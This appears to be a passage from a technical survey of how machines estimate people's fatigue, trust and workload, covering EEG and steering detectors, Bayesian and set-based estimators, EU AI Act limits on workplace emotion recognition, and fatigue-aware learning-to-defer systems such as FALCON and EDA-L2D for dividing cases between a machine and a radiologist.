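The EEG figures come from *DeltaGateNet* (Yip, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The higher column also makes the detector look better than it is because each driver in the three-level data contributed one simulated drive of about two hours. Even the 82% therefore does not show that a detector fitted to a driver on one day would work for that driver on another. The labels were indirect measures of fatigue. The three-level labels were based on how far the driver's eyelids had closed, and the two-level labels on slow reactions to a drifting car.

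Averages over new people also hide large differences between them. *Synheart Capacity* (2026) reports a detector of stress from wearable signals that averaged 70% on 21 held-out people, where guessing would give 50%. Individual scores ranged from 51% to 98%, and an employer could not tell whom the detector works for without testing each person. *Why Nonlinear Models Matter* (2025) found average accuracy on new people of 71% for data on stress and exercise, 63% for exam performance and 50% for cognitive load, the state that most interests designers of semi-automated work.

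Calibration recovers some of the loss. When Sale and colleagues trained a separate model for each person on two minutes of video at each level of difficulty, accuracy was 50%. With more data it rose to 73% and was still rising. Collecting this data requires giving each person work of known difficulty, which is easy in a simulator but awkward in a hospital. *Calibration-Free EEG-based Driver Drowsiness Detection with Online Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) instead uses a trained model that adjusts to a new driver's signals as they arrive. Those signals are unlabelled, so there is no direct check that the adjustment improved accuracy.

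A change of task causes a similar loss. The detectors in *REVELIO* were worse at separating high load from low on kinds of task they had not been trained on, and their predicted probabilities were also less accurate on those tasks. The largest drop was between the memory test and driving.

The evidence on steering is weaker than its published scores suggest. In *Comparison of Lightweight Methods for Vehicle Dynamics-Based Driver Drowsiness Detection*, Nakagama, Ishii and Yoshizoe (2025) rebuilt three methods with reported accuracy of 91% to 98%, one of them originally designed to detect phone calls at the wheel, and tested them on a public data set of 82 people in a driving simulator. The method with the highest reported score reached 97% on its own training data but only 65% on data held back from training. The other two fell to 51% and 70% on the held-back data. Because the data and labels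 differed from the originals, this does not prove the original results wrong, but the researchers suspect that some of the published scores were measured on training data.

Their own method reached 88% accuracy. They labelled the lowest 60% of EEG drowsiness scores as awake and the highest 22% as drowsy. If they discarded the windows in between, always answering "awake" would have scored about 73%. They do not say that they kept each driver's data in either the training set or the test set, not both, and neighbouring three-second windows overlapped by half. The 88% may therefore be too high for drivers the method was not trained on. The data also came from a straight road, and they warn that bends or busy traffic would change the signals.

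*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes estimating cognitive load from a vessel's own records instead of body sensors. Its example is a submarine sailor who must review many security alerts, and it rejects EEG and heart-rate monitors as too fragile and invasive for use on watch. Signs of high load would include more than 15 tracked contacts or at least three manoeuvres in the past hour. Such a system needs no personal calibration, but it measures the demands of the situation, and two sailors may cope with the same demands very differently. Nobody has yet tested whether these records predict how well people review alerts.

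### Predict, compare, correct

Since no signal is reliable alone, estimators accumulate evidence over time. They need the two parts of the general model of a person's state: how the state $x$ changes from one moment to the next given the inputs $u$, and how it shows in the observations $y$. The estimator first predicts the state from its previous estimate,

$$\hat P(x_t)=\sum_{x_{t-1}}P(x_t\mid x_{t-1},u_{t-1})\,P(x_{t-1}\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}),$$

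and then compares this prediction with the new observation and corrects it by Bayes' rule:

$$P(x_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_t)=\frac{P(y_t\mid x_t)\,\hat P(x_t)}{\sum_{x}P(y_t\mid x)\,\hat P(x)}.$$

The estimator can combine simultaneous signals by multiplying their probabilities if the signals are independent for a given state. When heart rate and skin conductance rise together for the same reason, as they often do, multiplying their probabilities counts the same evidence twice, as in correlation neglect.

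*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) provides numbers for a worked example. In an online hospital simulation, 16 people each handled 60 medicine deliveries. They could let a robot make each delivery on its own or steer it by hand, and they also had a counting task. The robot succeeded three times in four. The researchers assumed that trust is either high or low and estimated the probabilities from all participants' choices together.

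Suppose one participant, Nadia, is as likely to have high trust as low, and the robot has just made a successful delivery. In the fitted model, people with high trust always keep it after a success, and people with low trust move to high trust 21% of the time. The predicted probability that Nadia now has high trust is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.605. The next delivery goes to several rooms. People with high trust send the robot on these deliveries 91% of the time and people with low trust 46% of the time, so the predicted probability that Nadia sends it is 0.73, but she steers it by hand.

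| | High trust | Low trust |
|---|---|---|
| Before the robot's success | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Prediction after the success | 0.605 | 0.395 |
| Chance of steering by hand in this state | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Prediction × chance | 0.054 | 0.213 |
| Corrected estimate | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The last row shows each product divided by their sum, 0.267. If Nadia had sent the robot, the estimate would have risen from 0.605 to 0.75, a much smaller change than her unexpected choice causes.

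The model then predicts Nadia's trust for the following delivery. A person with high trust has an 86% chance of losing it after delivering by hand, so the estimated chance that she still has high trust is 0.20 × 0.14, or about 3%. That is a drastic conclusion from one choice, since she may have finished her counting early and had time to steer. The model doesn't include workload, so it treats steering by hand as a sign of distrust whatever the reason.

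Mangalindan and colleagues compared their estimates with trust ratings from 1 to 10 that participants gave after every delivery. Averaged over three deliveries at a time, the estimated probability of high trust rose with the ratings. This supports the estimates because they had not used the ratings to fit the model, although the ratings came from the same people whose choices they had used to fit it.

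### What the estimators assume

The names of common estimators overlap. A dynamic Bayesian network is any model that uses probabilities to link hidden states and observations across time, and the model of Nadia is a simple one. A Kalman filter is the version for numbers that change linearly with bell-shaped noise. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, adds the effects of the machine's actions and a score for the results, so that the machine can choose what to do next. A particle filter can do the calculations for any of them.

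Xu and Dudek (2015) built OPTIMo, the early model of trust in robots, for people supervising an aerial robot. It treats trust as a level that changes continuously. *Trust-Aware Planning* (2021) lists the model's evidence as whether the robot succeeded, whether the person intervened, whether trust had gone up or down, and occasional ratings between 0 and 1. The model uses the frequent, easily collected observations of behaviour to update its estimate between ratings.

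Akash and colleagues built a POMDP so that a robot could decide how much information to show. It has two levels of trust, two of workload, and 12 combinations of recommendation, previous experience and amount of information. They assumed that trust affects only agreement with the robot and that workload affects only response time. This assumption keeps the number of transition probabilities at 48, instead of the 144 needed for four joint states, but the model then treats an overloaded person who agrees without thinking as trusting. They recruited 221 people, removed 25 with implausibly long response times, and fitted a single model of the average person to 588 missions from the remaining 196.

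In that model, people with high trust agree with the robot 97.9% of the time, and people with low trust disagree 99.7% of the time. Starting from even odds, one disagreement lowers the probability of high trust to 2%, so the hidden state is hardly more than a record of the person's latest answer. In the hospital model, people with low trust still send the robot about half the time. The share of people who begin at high trust also differs, at 87% in one model and 6% in the other. Part of that gap may come from the participants or from robot failures during the hospital practice trials, but "trust" also describes different behaviour in each model, so a threshold for "low trust" in one system should not be reused in another.

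The Kalman filter's correction is easy to do by hand. If the predicted level of trust has variance $P$ and the observation has variance $R$, then

$$\text{new estimate}=\text{prediction}+\frac{P}{P+R}\,(\text{observation}-\text{prediction}).$$

If the prediction is 0.60 with a variance of 0.01, and a driver reports 0.40 on a scale whose answers have a variance of 0.03, the new estimate is 0.60 − 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.55. The filter has few parameters, so a separate model for each person is feasible. But it assumes that noise follows a bell curve, which fits poorly with yes-or-no observations such as whether a driver has switched the automation on.

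A particle filter does not have this restriction. It keeps perhaps a thousand guesses about the person's state, moves each one forward in time with some random noise, and gives more weight to the guesses that best explain what the person did. From time to time it copies the guesses with high weight and discards those with low weight. The noise can follow any distribution a computer can sample from, but the modeller still has to specify it.

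| Estimator | Form of the state | What it assumes about noise | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Bayesian network | Levels or numbers | A probability for every link, chosen or estimated | Grows with the number of links |
| Kalman filter | Numbers that change linearly | Bell-shaped, of known size | Fairly little, if numerical observations arrive regularly |
| POMDP | Usually a few levels | A probability for every state and action | Much, often pooled over people |
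| Particle filter | Any | Any distribution that can be simulated | As much as the model behind it, plus more computing |
| Set-based estimator | Numbers between limits | Only a largest possible size | One long session per person in the experiment on drivers |

Pooling data from many people makes it feasible to fit the larger models but hides differences between individuals. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, fitted a separate model to each of 39 people who worked with four simulated drones. They found three types of people, which they named Bayesian decision makers, oscillators and disbelievers. A single model of all 39 would probably describe the oscillators and disbelievers badly.

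### A set-based estimator for drivers

In *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (August 2026), Jeevanandam and Jain list ten earlier estimators of people's states, all probabilistic. They argue that one person seldom provides enough data to learn how the noise is distributed. Their estimator assumes only that the noise never exceeds a certain size, and it outputs a range of possible states with no probabilities attached.

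They tested it on 20 people aged 19 to 33 in a driving simulator at Purdue University. The simulated car had Level 3 automation, meaning it could drive itself but the driver might have to take over. Each person made one continuous drive and could switch the automation on or off at will. Construction zones, where the car had to merge into the opposite lane, made parts of the route harder. While stopped at certain stop signs and red lights, drivers rated their trust in the automation, their mental workload and the current risk of an accident from 0 to 100 in steps of 5.

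The model has one equation for all three states, with the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$x_{k+1}=A x_k+B d_k+C+w_k,\qquad |w_k|\le\varepsilon.$$

Here $k$ counts seconds, $d_k$ is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere, and $w_k$ is everything the model leaves out. $A$ sets how much of each state carries over, $B$ the effect of construction and $C$ the drift towards a usual level. The model sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Jeevanandam and Jain fitted $A$, $B$ and $C$ separately for each driver on the first part of the drive. They then chose the smallest noise limits that could account for all of that driver's ratings. Finally, they fitted a small decision tree to find which states went with using the automation. One participant, for example, tended to use it when perceived risk was below 0.3 and trust above 0.65.

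During the rest of the drive, the estimator worked by elimination. Suppose a driver's trust lies between 0.50 and 0.70, nine-tenths of it carries over each second, the drift adds 0.05 and the noise is at most 0.02 in either direction. A second later, her trust must lie between 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.48 and 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.70. She keeps the automation on, which she has only ever done with trust above 0.60, so the range shrinks to 0.60–0.70. At a red light she reports 0.55, and allowing 0.08 either way for imprecise answers narrows the range to 0.60–0.63. Had she reported 0.40, no value would have fitted both her answer and her behaviour. When the range is empty, the estimator treats its model of her as wrong and refits it at the next report, whereas a probabilistic filter gives no equally clear sign of a wrong model.

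The analysis excluded five of the 20 drivers. Two crashed, and three never switched between automated and manual driving in the first part, so the decision tree had no switches to learn from. The second reason matters in practice because a driver who never turns the automation off may be the one a safety system most needs to model.

Jeevanandam and Jain analysed the remaining 15, though their table of results lists 14. They checked how often the range estimated before using a driver's latest ratings was compatible with those ratings. It was compatible at least 75% of the time for 11 drivers, including four at 100%, and 50% of the time for the two worst. The percentages look like three answers out of four or four out of five, so each probably rests on a handful of ratings. A wide range also passes the check easily. Two of the four perfect scores came with ranges that covered 34% and 38% of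 all possible states on average, while another driver's covered only 0.4%, which is far more impressive.

The second test was to forecast whether the driver would be using the automation some seconds later. The table gives the average AUC, the chance that the forecast ranks a random moment of automated driving above a random moment of manual driving. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Seconds ahead | Model without new observations | Particle filter | Set-based estimator |
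|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| 45 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 60 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The set-based estimator has the highest average at every forecast distance, but its lead is 0.02 at 15 seconds and 0.06 at 60, while individual drivers' scores have a standard deviation of 0.20 or more. With so few drivers, the smaller gaps could easily be chance, and the particle filter's median was slightly higher at 15 seconds. Forecasts also improved with distance, which is odd. Jeevanandam and Jain attribute this to the accumulated record of each driver's choices. But forecasts for different distances cover somewhat different moments of the drive, so comparing methods within a row is safer than comparing scores down a column.

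The particle filter may have been at a disadvantage. Jeevanandam and Jain gave it the same model of each driver and 1,000 particles, but its noise followed a bell curve with a standard deviation equal to the limit $\varepsilon$. Values from a bell curve fall more than one standard deviation from the mean about a third of the time, so the particle filter had to allow for larger disturbances than the set-based method did. The set-based method also uses probabilities, because it treats every state in its range as equally likely when turning the range into a forecast.

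The larger limits come from the experiment. All the drivers were young, and each model came from a single session. The automation completed the whole route without an error, although the drivers did not know that it would. The results therefore cannot show whether the estimator would work where it would be most useful, in tracking a sudden loss of trust after a failure or detecting a driver who relies on automation that is about to make a mistake.

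### What an employer in the European Union may measure

A hospital or haulage firm that wanted to use such estimators would also need to know which states it may legally infer. Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education. Recital 44, an explanatory passage in the Act, exempts systems sold strictly for medical or safety reasons.

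The EU AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work does not cover fatigue. Recital 18 defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. The definition excludes systems that detect physical states such as pain and fatigue, for example those that detect tiredness in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. According to DataGuidance, the Dutch data protection authority reads the ban the same way.

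Trust, workload and stress are harder to classify. The recital's examples of emotions include anger, satisfaction and contempt but none of these three, though Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* notes that the list is not exhaustive. A wristband that reports stress to a manager looks legally risky for the employer unless it serves only safety. An estimator that works from button presses and direct questions, like the one for drivers, probably uses no biometric data and would then fall outside the definition, even if it estimated the same state as a system that reads faces.

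Article 14 of the Act requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that humans can oversee them and overseers can stay aware of their own possible automation bias, which it mentions by name. It does not require anyone to measure this bias or to show that awareness reduces it, and Parasuraman and Manzey's review makes it doubtful that awareness does.

Article 14 does not apply yet. The EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* (2026). Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Employers must already obey the ban on reading emotions, but the oversight duties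 do not begin for another year or more.

EU law goes further for drivers. Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 requires new cars, vans, lorries and buses to carry a system that monitors drivers and warns them when they are drowsy. The EU's criterion for drowsiness is the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, according to *Towards Generalizable Drowsiness Monitoring with Physiological Sensors* (2025). People rate their own sleepiness on this scale, so the legal standard for the detectors relies on self-reports, which people short of sleep often get wrong.

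One argument against monitoring workers is that employers have power over them. An employee can hardly refuse a sensor that the employer wants. Recital 44 warns that this power, combined with the intrusiveness of these systems, could lead to unfavourable treatment of individuals or whole groups. The recital also objects to the technology's "limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability", as quoted in Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (2025). The drop from 85% to 43% on unfamiliar faces illustrates the poor generalisation, though it concerns workload rather than emotion. A manager who acted on a detector of that quality would penalise many people for states they were not in.

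Both objections also apply to fatigue, which the ban does not cover. A camera that measures how far a lorry driver's eyelids have closed also records the driver's face, and an employer could keep the recording and use it later for discipline or to infer moods. Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 limits this danger in vehicles. Drowsiness systems may keep only the data needed for the warning, must delete it immediately after processing and may not pass it to third parties. A hospital could voluntarily adopt the same limits, so that a fatigue estimate prompts the radiologist to take a break but is not reported to her manager. The hospital would then lack the records it needs to check whether the estimates are right, unless she agreed to share them.

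## Dividing cases when human reliability changes

A system that estimates a radiologist is tiring can suggest a break, but it can also change which scans it sends her and which it decides itself. Learning to defer is a way of training a model to divide cases between itself and a person. Online platforms already divide work in roughly this way. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes how software filters out posts that are easy to recognise as inappropriate, while human moderators screen the rest.

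### The rule for handing over a case

A system that learns to defer has two parts. A classifier $h$ gives the machine's answer to a case $x$. A deferral rule $r$ equals 1 if the case goes to the expert and 0 if the machine answers. If $y$ is the correct answer and $m$ is the expert's answer, the share of cases that the pair gets wrong is

$$L(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf 1[h(x)\ne y]\;\mathbf 1[r(x)=0]\;+\;\mathbf 1[m\ne y]\;\mathbf 1[r(x)=1]\Big],$$

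where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. To make this share as small as possible, the machine should give its most likely answer, and it should defer when

$$P(m=y\mid x)\;\ge\;\max_{y'}P(y'\mid x).$$

The system should give a case to the expert when she is more likely than the machine to be right on it. A radiologist who is less accurate than the machine overall should therefore still get the scans on which she does better. Her chance of being right is higher when she knows something the machine does not. The system can also account for her time. If her reading time is counted as equivalent to five errors per hundred scans, she should get only the scans on which she is at least 5 percentage points more accurate.

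This loss is hard to train on. Training adjusts a model in many small steps, and one step usually leaves the number of errors unchanged, so the loss doesn't show which direction would help. Mozannar and Sontag replace it with a smooth loss that treats "defer" as one more possible answer. When checking a scan for a tumour, the model divides 100% among "tumour", "no tumour" and "defer". The new loss rewards a larger share for the correct answer and, if the expert got that training case right, for "defer".

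Suppose scans like this one show a tumour 70% of the time and the radiologist reads them correctly 80% of the time. The shares that minimise the new loss are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.8, each divided by their total of 1.8. That gives 39% for "tumour", 17% for "no tumour" and 44% for "defer". "Defer" has the largest share, so the radiologist reads the scan. If she were right only 60% of the time, the shares would be 44%, 19% and 38%, and the machine would answer "tumour". Mozannar and Sontag prove that minimising this loss leads to the same decisions as the optimal rule, assuming unlimited data and a model flexible enough to learn any pattern.

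A less flexible model gains from learning both parts together. Suppose 60 of every 100 scans are ordinary and 40 show dense tissue, and the radiologist is right on 95% of the ordinary scans and 65% of the dense ones. A small model can get 90% right on one kind, but then gets only 60% right on the other. If it trains alone, it will learn the ordinary scans, because there are more of them. It is then worse than she is on both kinds, so the pair gets 83 scans right, as many as she would alone. If it trains with her answers, it can learn the dense scans instead, and the pair gets 93 right.

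### The assumption of a constant expert

Each training example consists of a case, its correct answer and the expert's answer. Mozannar and Sontag assume that the expert's answers come from one probability distribution that depends only on the case and its correct answer, not on the time of day or the number of cases already handled. A model trained on whole days of records therefore learns the average of the expert's accuracy when fresh and when tired.

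In the earlier handover example, the trained rule would compare the radiologist's average accuracy of 82.5% with the machine's 82% and send her every scan. The pair would then get 82.5 scans right per hundred instead of 86.

Specialisation can leave a pair without a good fallback. If the radiologist paired with the dense-tissue machine tires and loses 20 points on both kinds of scan, the pair's score falls from 93 to 81. Giving the machine the ordinary scans would not help, because it gets only 60% of them right and she still gets 75%.

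Assuming that an expert's reliability never changes also lets the system treat each case separately, because handing over one case doesn't affect the next. If the expert tires, each handover makes them less reliable on later cases.

### Counting the cases a person has handled

Zhang and colleagues built this cost into a system called FALCON (Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation). Its state consists of the current case and the number of cases $\rho$ that the person has handled so far. The number changes by a simple rule:

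$$\rho_{t+1}=\begin{cases}\rho_t+1 & \text{if the person decides case } t\\ \rho_t & \text{if the machine decides it.}\end{cases}$$

After a short warm-up, the person's accuracy on the fatigue curve falls as $\rho$ rises, so sending them a case now lowers their accuracy on every later case.

In the curve's first example, the person is as accurate as a machine that is right 80% of the time on every case when $0.7+0.3/(1+e^{0.1(\rho-37.5)})=0.8$, which gives $\rho\approx 44$. The person is more accurate for about the first 44 cases, and the machine is more accurate after that. In a session of 100 cases, the person alone would get about 81 right and the machine alone 80, while handing over from the person to the machine at that point would get about 85 right. In a session of 200 cases with the same settings, the machine would become more accurate after about 82 cases.

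If the machine is equally good on every case, it doesn't matter which cases the person takes, only how many. The choice matters when some cases are harder for the machine. Suppose a person has handled 20 cases and is now right 95.6% of the time. An easy case arrives on which the machine is 90% accurate, and 30 hard cases will follow on which it is only 60% accurate.

| Expected correct answers | Person takes the easy case | Machine takes the easy case |
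|---|---|---|
| Easy case | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 30 hard cases, all decided by the person | 25.88 | 26.07 |
| Total | 26.84 | 26.97 |

Handing the easy case to the person moves each of the 30 hard cases one step further along the fatigue curve, and the small losses add up to more than the gain on the easy case. In effect, the extra case adds only the accuracy that the person will have on the last case of the day, here 77%. The rule for a constant expert would still hand it over, because 95.6% is more than 90%.

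FALCON learns such trade-offs by reinforcement learning over many simulated sessions, with one point for each correct answer. It must also keep the person's share of the cases between a lower and an upper limit, and during training a penalty grows whenever the share falls outside them. For instance, limits of 55% and 65% give a coverage (the share of cases the machine decides) of about 40%.

Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four methods that ignore workload, using photographs in 100 categories. Each method trained on the pattern of fatigue it would face, and the table gives its accuracy averaged over all levels of coverage.

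| Simulated person | Best method that ignores workload | FALCON |
|---|---|---|
| Stays above 80% accuracy | 78.8 | 79.6 |
| Tires gradually | 73.1 | 76.9 |
| Falls from above 90% to below 50% within 80 cases | 67.4 | 72.4 |

The advantage grows with fatigue. For the person who hardly tired, sharing the cases was no better than leaving them all to one party. FALCON also led when trained on a broad range of fatigue curves instead of the one used in the test. On this image set and three others, including slides of colon tissue, it led the next best method by 0.9 to 3.0 points.

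These results show that tracking workload helps when workload determines accuracy, which the simulation assumes. At any given workload, the simulated person is equally likely to err on every image, and so has neither special skills nor private information, the usual reasons for involving an expert. The gains can therefore come only from the timing of handovers and the machine's confidence. Real people would probably tire faster under such a system than when working through an ordinary list, because the system would tend to pass them the difficult cases.

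### Learning from recent answers

FALCON needs a fatigue curve, or at least a plausible range of curves, to train on. Mou and colleagues avoid choosing a formula. Their system, EDA-L2D (Expert-Drift-Adapted Learning to Defer), keeps the optimal rule but lets the expert's chance of being right depend on the time $t$:

$$P_t(m_t=y\mid x)\;\ge\;\max_{y'}P(y'\mid x).$$

A recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one case to the next, receives each case along with whether the expert's latest known answer was right. During training, this feedback is available for every case. In use, it is available only for cases the system has deferred to the expert, so the network keeps receiving the last known result until the next deferral.

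Mou and colleagues tested EDA-L2D on sequences of 50 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They based the simulated experts on three of the online workers in CIFAR-10H. Worker 454 was nearly perfect for about the first 120 of 200 photographs and then deteriorated sharply. Worker 1004 had a temporary lapse, and worker 54 declined mildly in the second half. For the last two rows of the table, the researchers replayed the workers' actual answers instead.

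| Accuracy of the system (%) | Worker 454 | Worker 1004 | Worker 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning to defer | 90.38 | 91.51 | 93.93 |
| EDA-L2D | 93.70 | 93.66 | 94.84 |
| EDA-L2D without feedback on the expert's answers | 93.34 | 93.62 | 94.80 |
| Ordinary, with the worker's real answers | 87.7 | 89.0 | 95.3 |
| EDA-L2D, with the worker's real answers | 91.5 | 90.8 | 96.1 |

With real answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, close to those in the simulation, although the last could be due to chance. This is useful evidence because real workers find some photographs harder than others, and simulated workers do not. But the replay used the same 200 answers per worker that the researchers had used to derive the accuracy curves for training, so it does not show how well the system would do in the same worker's next session.

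Withholding all feedback lowered performance by at most 0.36 points, which is surprising for a system meant to learn from recent answers. The drop was small because the simulated expert followed the same curve in training and testing. Once the network had learned that worker 454 gets worse after about the 30th photograph in a sequence, it needed little information beyond the position in the sequence. A simpler version, with a separate deferral rule for each of the 50 positions and no information about past answers, did just as well, reaching 93.83% for worker 454.

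Most of the measured gain therefore comes from knowing in advance when a person will get worse, which an employer seldom knows. Feedback matters more when the person departs from the usual pattern. Mou and colleagues lowered the expert's accuracy by 15 points for five photographs in a row, without retraining the system. For worker 454, feedback added 0.58 points, up from 0.37 at the same positions without the dip. But the system's lead over ordinary learning to defer shrank from 3.3 points to 2.4. For worker 54, the lead fell from 0.9 points to 0.15.

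In another test, the sequence continued for ten photographs beyond the training length, with worker 54's accuracy 10 points below its last level. EDA-L2D then scored 1.6 points less than the method that ignores time, so using a learned pattern can lower the score when the person stops following it.

Feedback is also less useful when it arrives late. When the system received the results only after every tenth photograph, their value for worker 454 fell from 0.36 points to 0.15. Wrong feedback did less damage, and results that were false 30% of the time still added 0.27 points. A screening programme could not provide useful feedback unless it mixed in old scans with known answers.

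### How large the change has to be

Tracking a person's accuracy improves decisions only when that accuracy goes from above the machine's to below it, or the reverse. If a radiologist reads a scan more accurately than the machine even when she is exhausted, she should get that scan at any hour.

The chest X-ray experiment by Mou and colleagues shows how much this condition matters. They simulated a radiologist whose accuracy varied over a working week, following the hourly pattern that Vosshenrich and colleagues had found in residents' reports in Basel. EDA-L2D raised the average AUC, the ranking score also used in the experiment on drivers, from 0.792 to 0.836 over 14 findings. With the emergency department's pattern, which had been measured separately, the average AUC rose from 0.774 to 0.806.

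But the researchers had enlarged the changes in accuracy. They first scaled the pattern to between 69.5% and 88.5%, the range that individual radiologists had reached on different findings in an earlier test. These changes were too small to alter who should decide. The researchers then widened the range to between 50%, which is no better than guessing, and 100%. They describe the result as a stress test, not an estimate of real performance.

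By a rough calculation, adapting the division of cases to ordinary fatigue may gain little. If a reader's accuracy drifts by 4 points over a session, only the scans on which the machine's accuracy lies within that 4-point band should be reassigned. If that is one scan in ten, adapting to the drift adds at most 0.4 correct answers per hundred scans.

Mou and colleagues also picked the three workers in the photograph experiment from the few whose accuracy had fallen by more than 10 points. Worker 454, who produced the largest gain, passed only 6 of 10 attention checks, below the 75% that the data set's makers required. The result may reflect a worker who stopped trying more than a diligent one who got tired.

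### Noticing that a person has recovered

Both systems handle recovery badly. FALCON's fatigue curve omits it. EDA-L2D can represent recovery, but it gets new evidence about the person only when it defers a case to them. If the person's last few results were poor, it may keep nearly all the cases and never detect that the person has improved. Mou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest deferring occasionally to gather feedback.

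Suppose a radiologist was right 70% of the time before a break and would be right 95% of the time if the break worked, while the machine is right 82% of the time. The system sends her one scan in 20 regardless of its estimate of her reliability, so she reads five of every 100 scans. The probability that she gets all five right is 77% if she has recovered and 17% if she has not, so five correct answers multiply the odds of recovery by about 4.6. If she has not recovered, giving her those five scans instead of the machine causes 0.6 extra errors on average. That is a small loss for the evidence gained, provided that somebody can promptly tell the system whether she was right.

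In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) present a system that learns who should answer each case as cases arrive, even when the available experts change from one case to the next. It finds out only whether the answer it used was right, so it occasionally tries a random choice. In the main version, it does this on the $t$-th case with probability $t^{-1/3}$, which is 10% at the 1,000th case and 5% at the 8,000th. They prove that, under certain conditions, the system's average shortfall against the best single rule of a given type shrinks towards zero.

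The method chooses at random among the machine's possible answers as well as among the experts, so some cases get a random label. That is tolerable when sorting news articles, as in the main experiment, but not in a hospital, where the random choices would have to be limited to handing cases over to a doctor. The rate of random trials also falls over time, which is awkward when the workforce keeps changing. The experiment used simulated experts whose accuracy drifted between perfect and guessing.

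Besides running random trials, a system can keep its estimates current by using what it learns about one expert to update its estimates for the others. *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this by using past records to model how experts' performance changes together. Its experts are forecasting models, not people. Colleagues on the same night shift might tire together in a similar way, but nobody has tested the method on them.

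### Experts the system has not met

A hospital's staff also changes, and the ordinary method would have to be retrained for each new doctor. In *Learning to Defer to a Population*, Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024) train one system, L2D-Pop, on many experts and then give it a small set of past answers from whoever is on duty. They suggest that a radiologist could supply these by reading a few old scans before her shift. One version looks for past cases similar to the current one, so it can defer to someone who is poor overall but good at this kind of case.

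In a simulation with one ambiguous group of cases, L2D-Pop never deferred to an expert who was right 1% of the time and deferred the whole group to one who was right 95% of the time. The ordinary method treated both experts the same. On photographs, traffic signs and pictures of skin lesions, L2D-Pop did best when the simulated experts had very different strengths, and its advantage shrank as they became more alike.

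Without the set of past answers, L2D-Pop assigned almost 99% of cases to the machine. This is safe only where the machine is better than a typical expert, but Tailor and colleagues call it safe. The set is also small, with 50 cases for the photographs. A radiologist who gets 40 of 50 right could have a true accuracy of about 67% to 89%, a range often too wide to determine who should decide.

A warm-up before the shift measures how accurate a person is when fresh, and Tailor and colleagues leave experts whose accuracy changes to future work. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, L2D-Pop scored below FALCON on all four sets of images. On three of them it also scored below a basic method that uses no information about individual experts, perhaps because past answers are a poor guide to someone whose accuracy keeps falling. Repeating the warm-up after lunch would help, but it would add more reading.

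### Tests on radiologists' real readings

All the systems above learned mainly from simulated experts. In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) describe their study as the first to test learning to defer on medical images with real human readings. They used Collab-CXR, a public set of 324 chest X-rays from the same research project as Agarwal and colleagues' X-ray data.

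| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 92.0% |
| Radiologists alone | 91.9% |
| Radiologists who see the AI's output | 92.3% |
| Ordinary learning to defer | 92.0% |
| Learning to defer, with a choice of whether the radiologist sees the AI's output | 97.5% |

Ordinary learning to defer did no better than the AI alone. Sun and colleagues suspect that 324 images were too few for it to learn a useful rule. On two larger sets, where the researchers had simulated the AI's answers, it beat the better of the AI and the radiologists by 1 to 4 points.

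The 97.5% is harder to interpret. The system reached it even when its only input was which of 14 findings it had to judge, such as a fracture or an enlarged heart. With that input, it can only pick one of the three kinds of reader for each finding. The three are almost equally accurate overall, so they must make their errors on quite different findings to produce such a large gain. That is possible, but the result needs repeating on other readings. The best score also came from a simple loss that predicts whether each reader will be right. A loss with the kind of guarantee that Mozannar and Sontag proved reached only 94.4%, so a guarantee that holds for unlimited data may help little with 324 images.

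The experiment provides no evidence about fatigue. Different radiologists had read different images, so Sun and colleagues pooled their answers into one average reader, which removes differences between people and changes over a day. A test of FALCON or EDA-L2D would need each person's readings over whole shifts, in order, with the correct answers.

None of these systems has yet assigned cases to working professionals in a live trial. Anyone running such a trial would also have to decide who may see the record of a person's errors. Mou and colleagues argue that this record should be used only for deferral decisions. They add that a system reduces human oversight when it takes cases away from people it rates as unreliable, so those people should be able to overrule it.

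## Choosing when to give advice

In much semi-automated work, the law or the employer requires a person to decide every case, but the system can still control when its advice appears. Showing advice on every case can do harm even if the advice is always correct, because someone who has seen a long run of advice she did not need may also ignore the advice she does need.

### Alert fatigue in clinics

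Hospitals call this problem alert fatigue. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies and drug interactions, and override rates can exceed 90%, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*. Overriding can become a habit, and clinicians then dismiss true alerts along with false ones.

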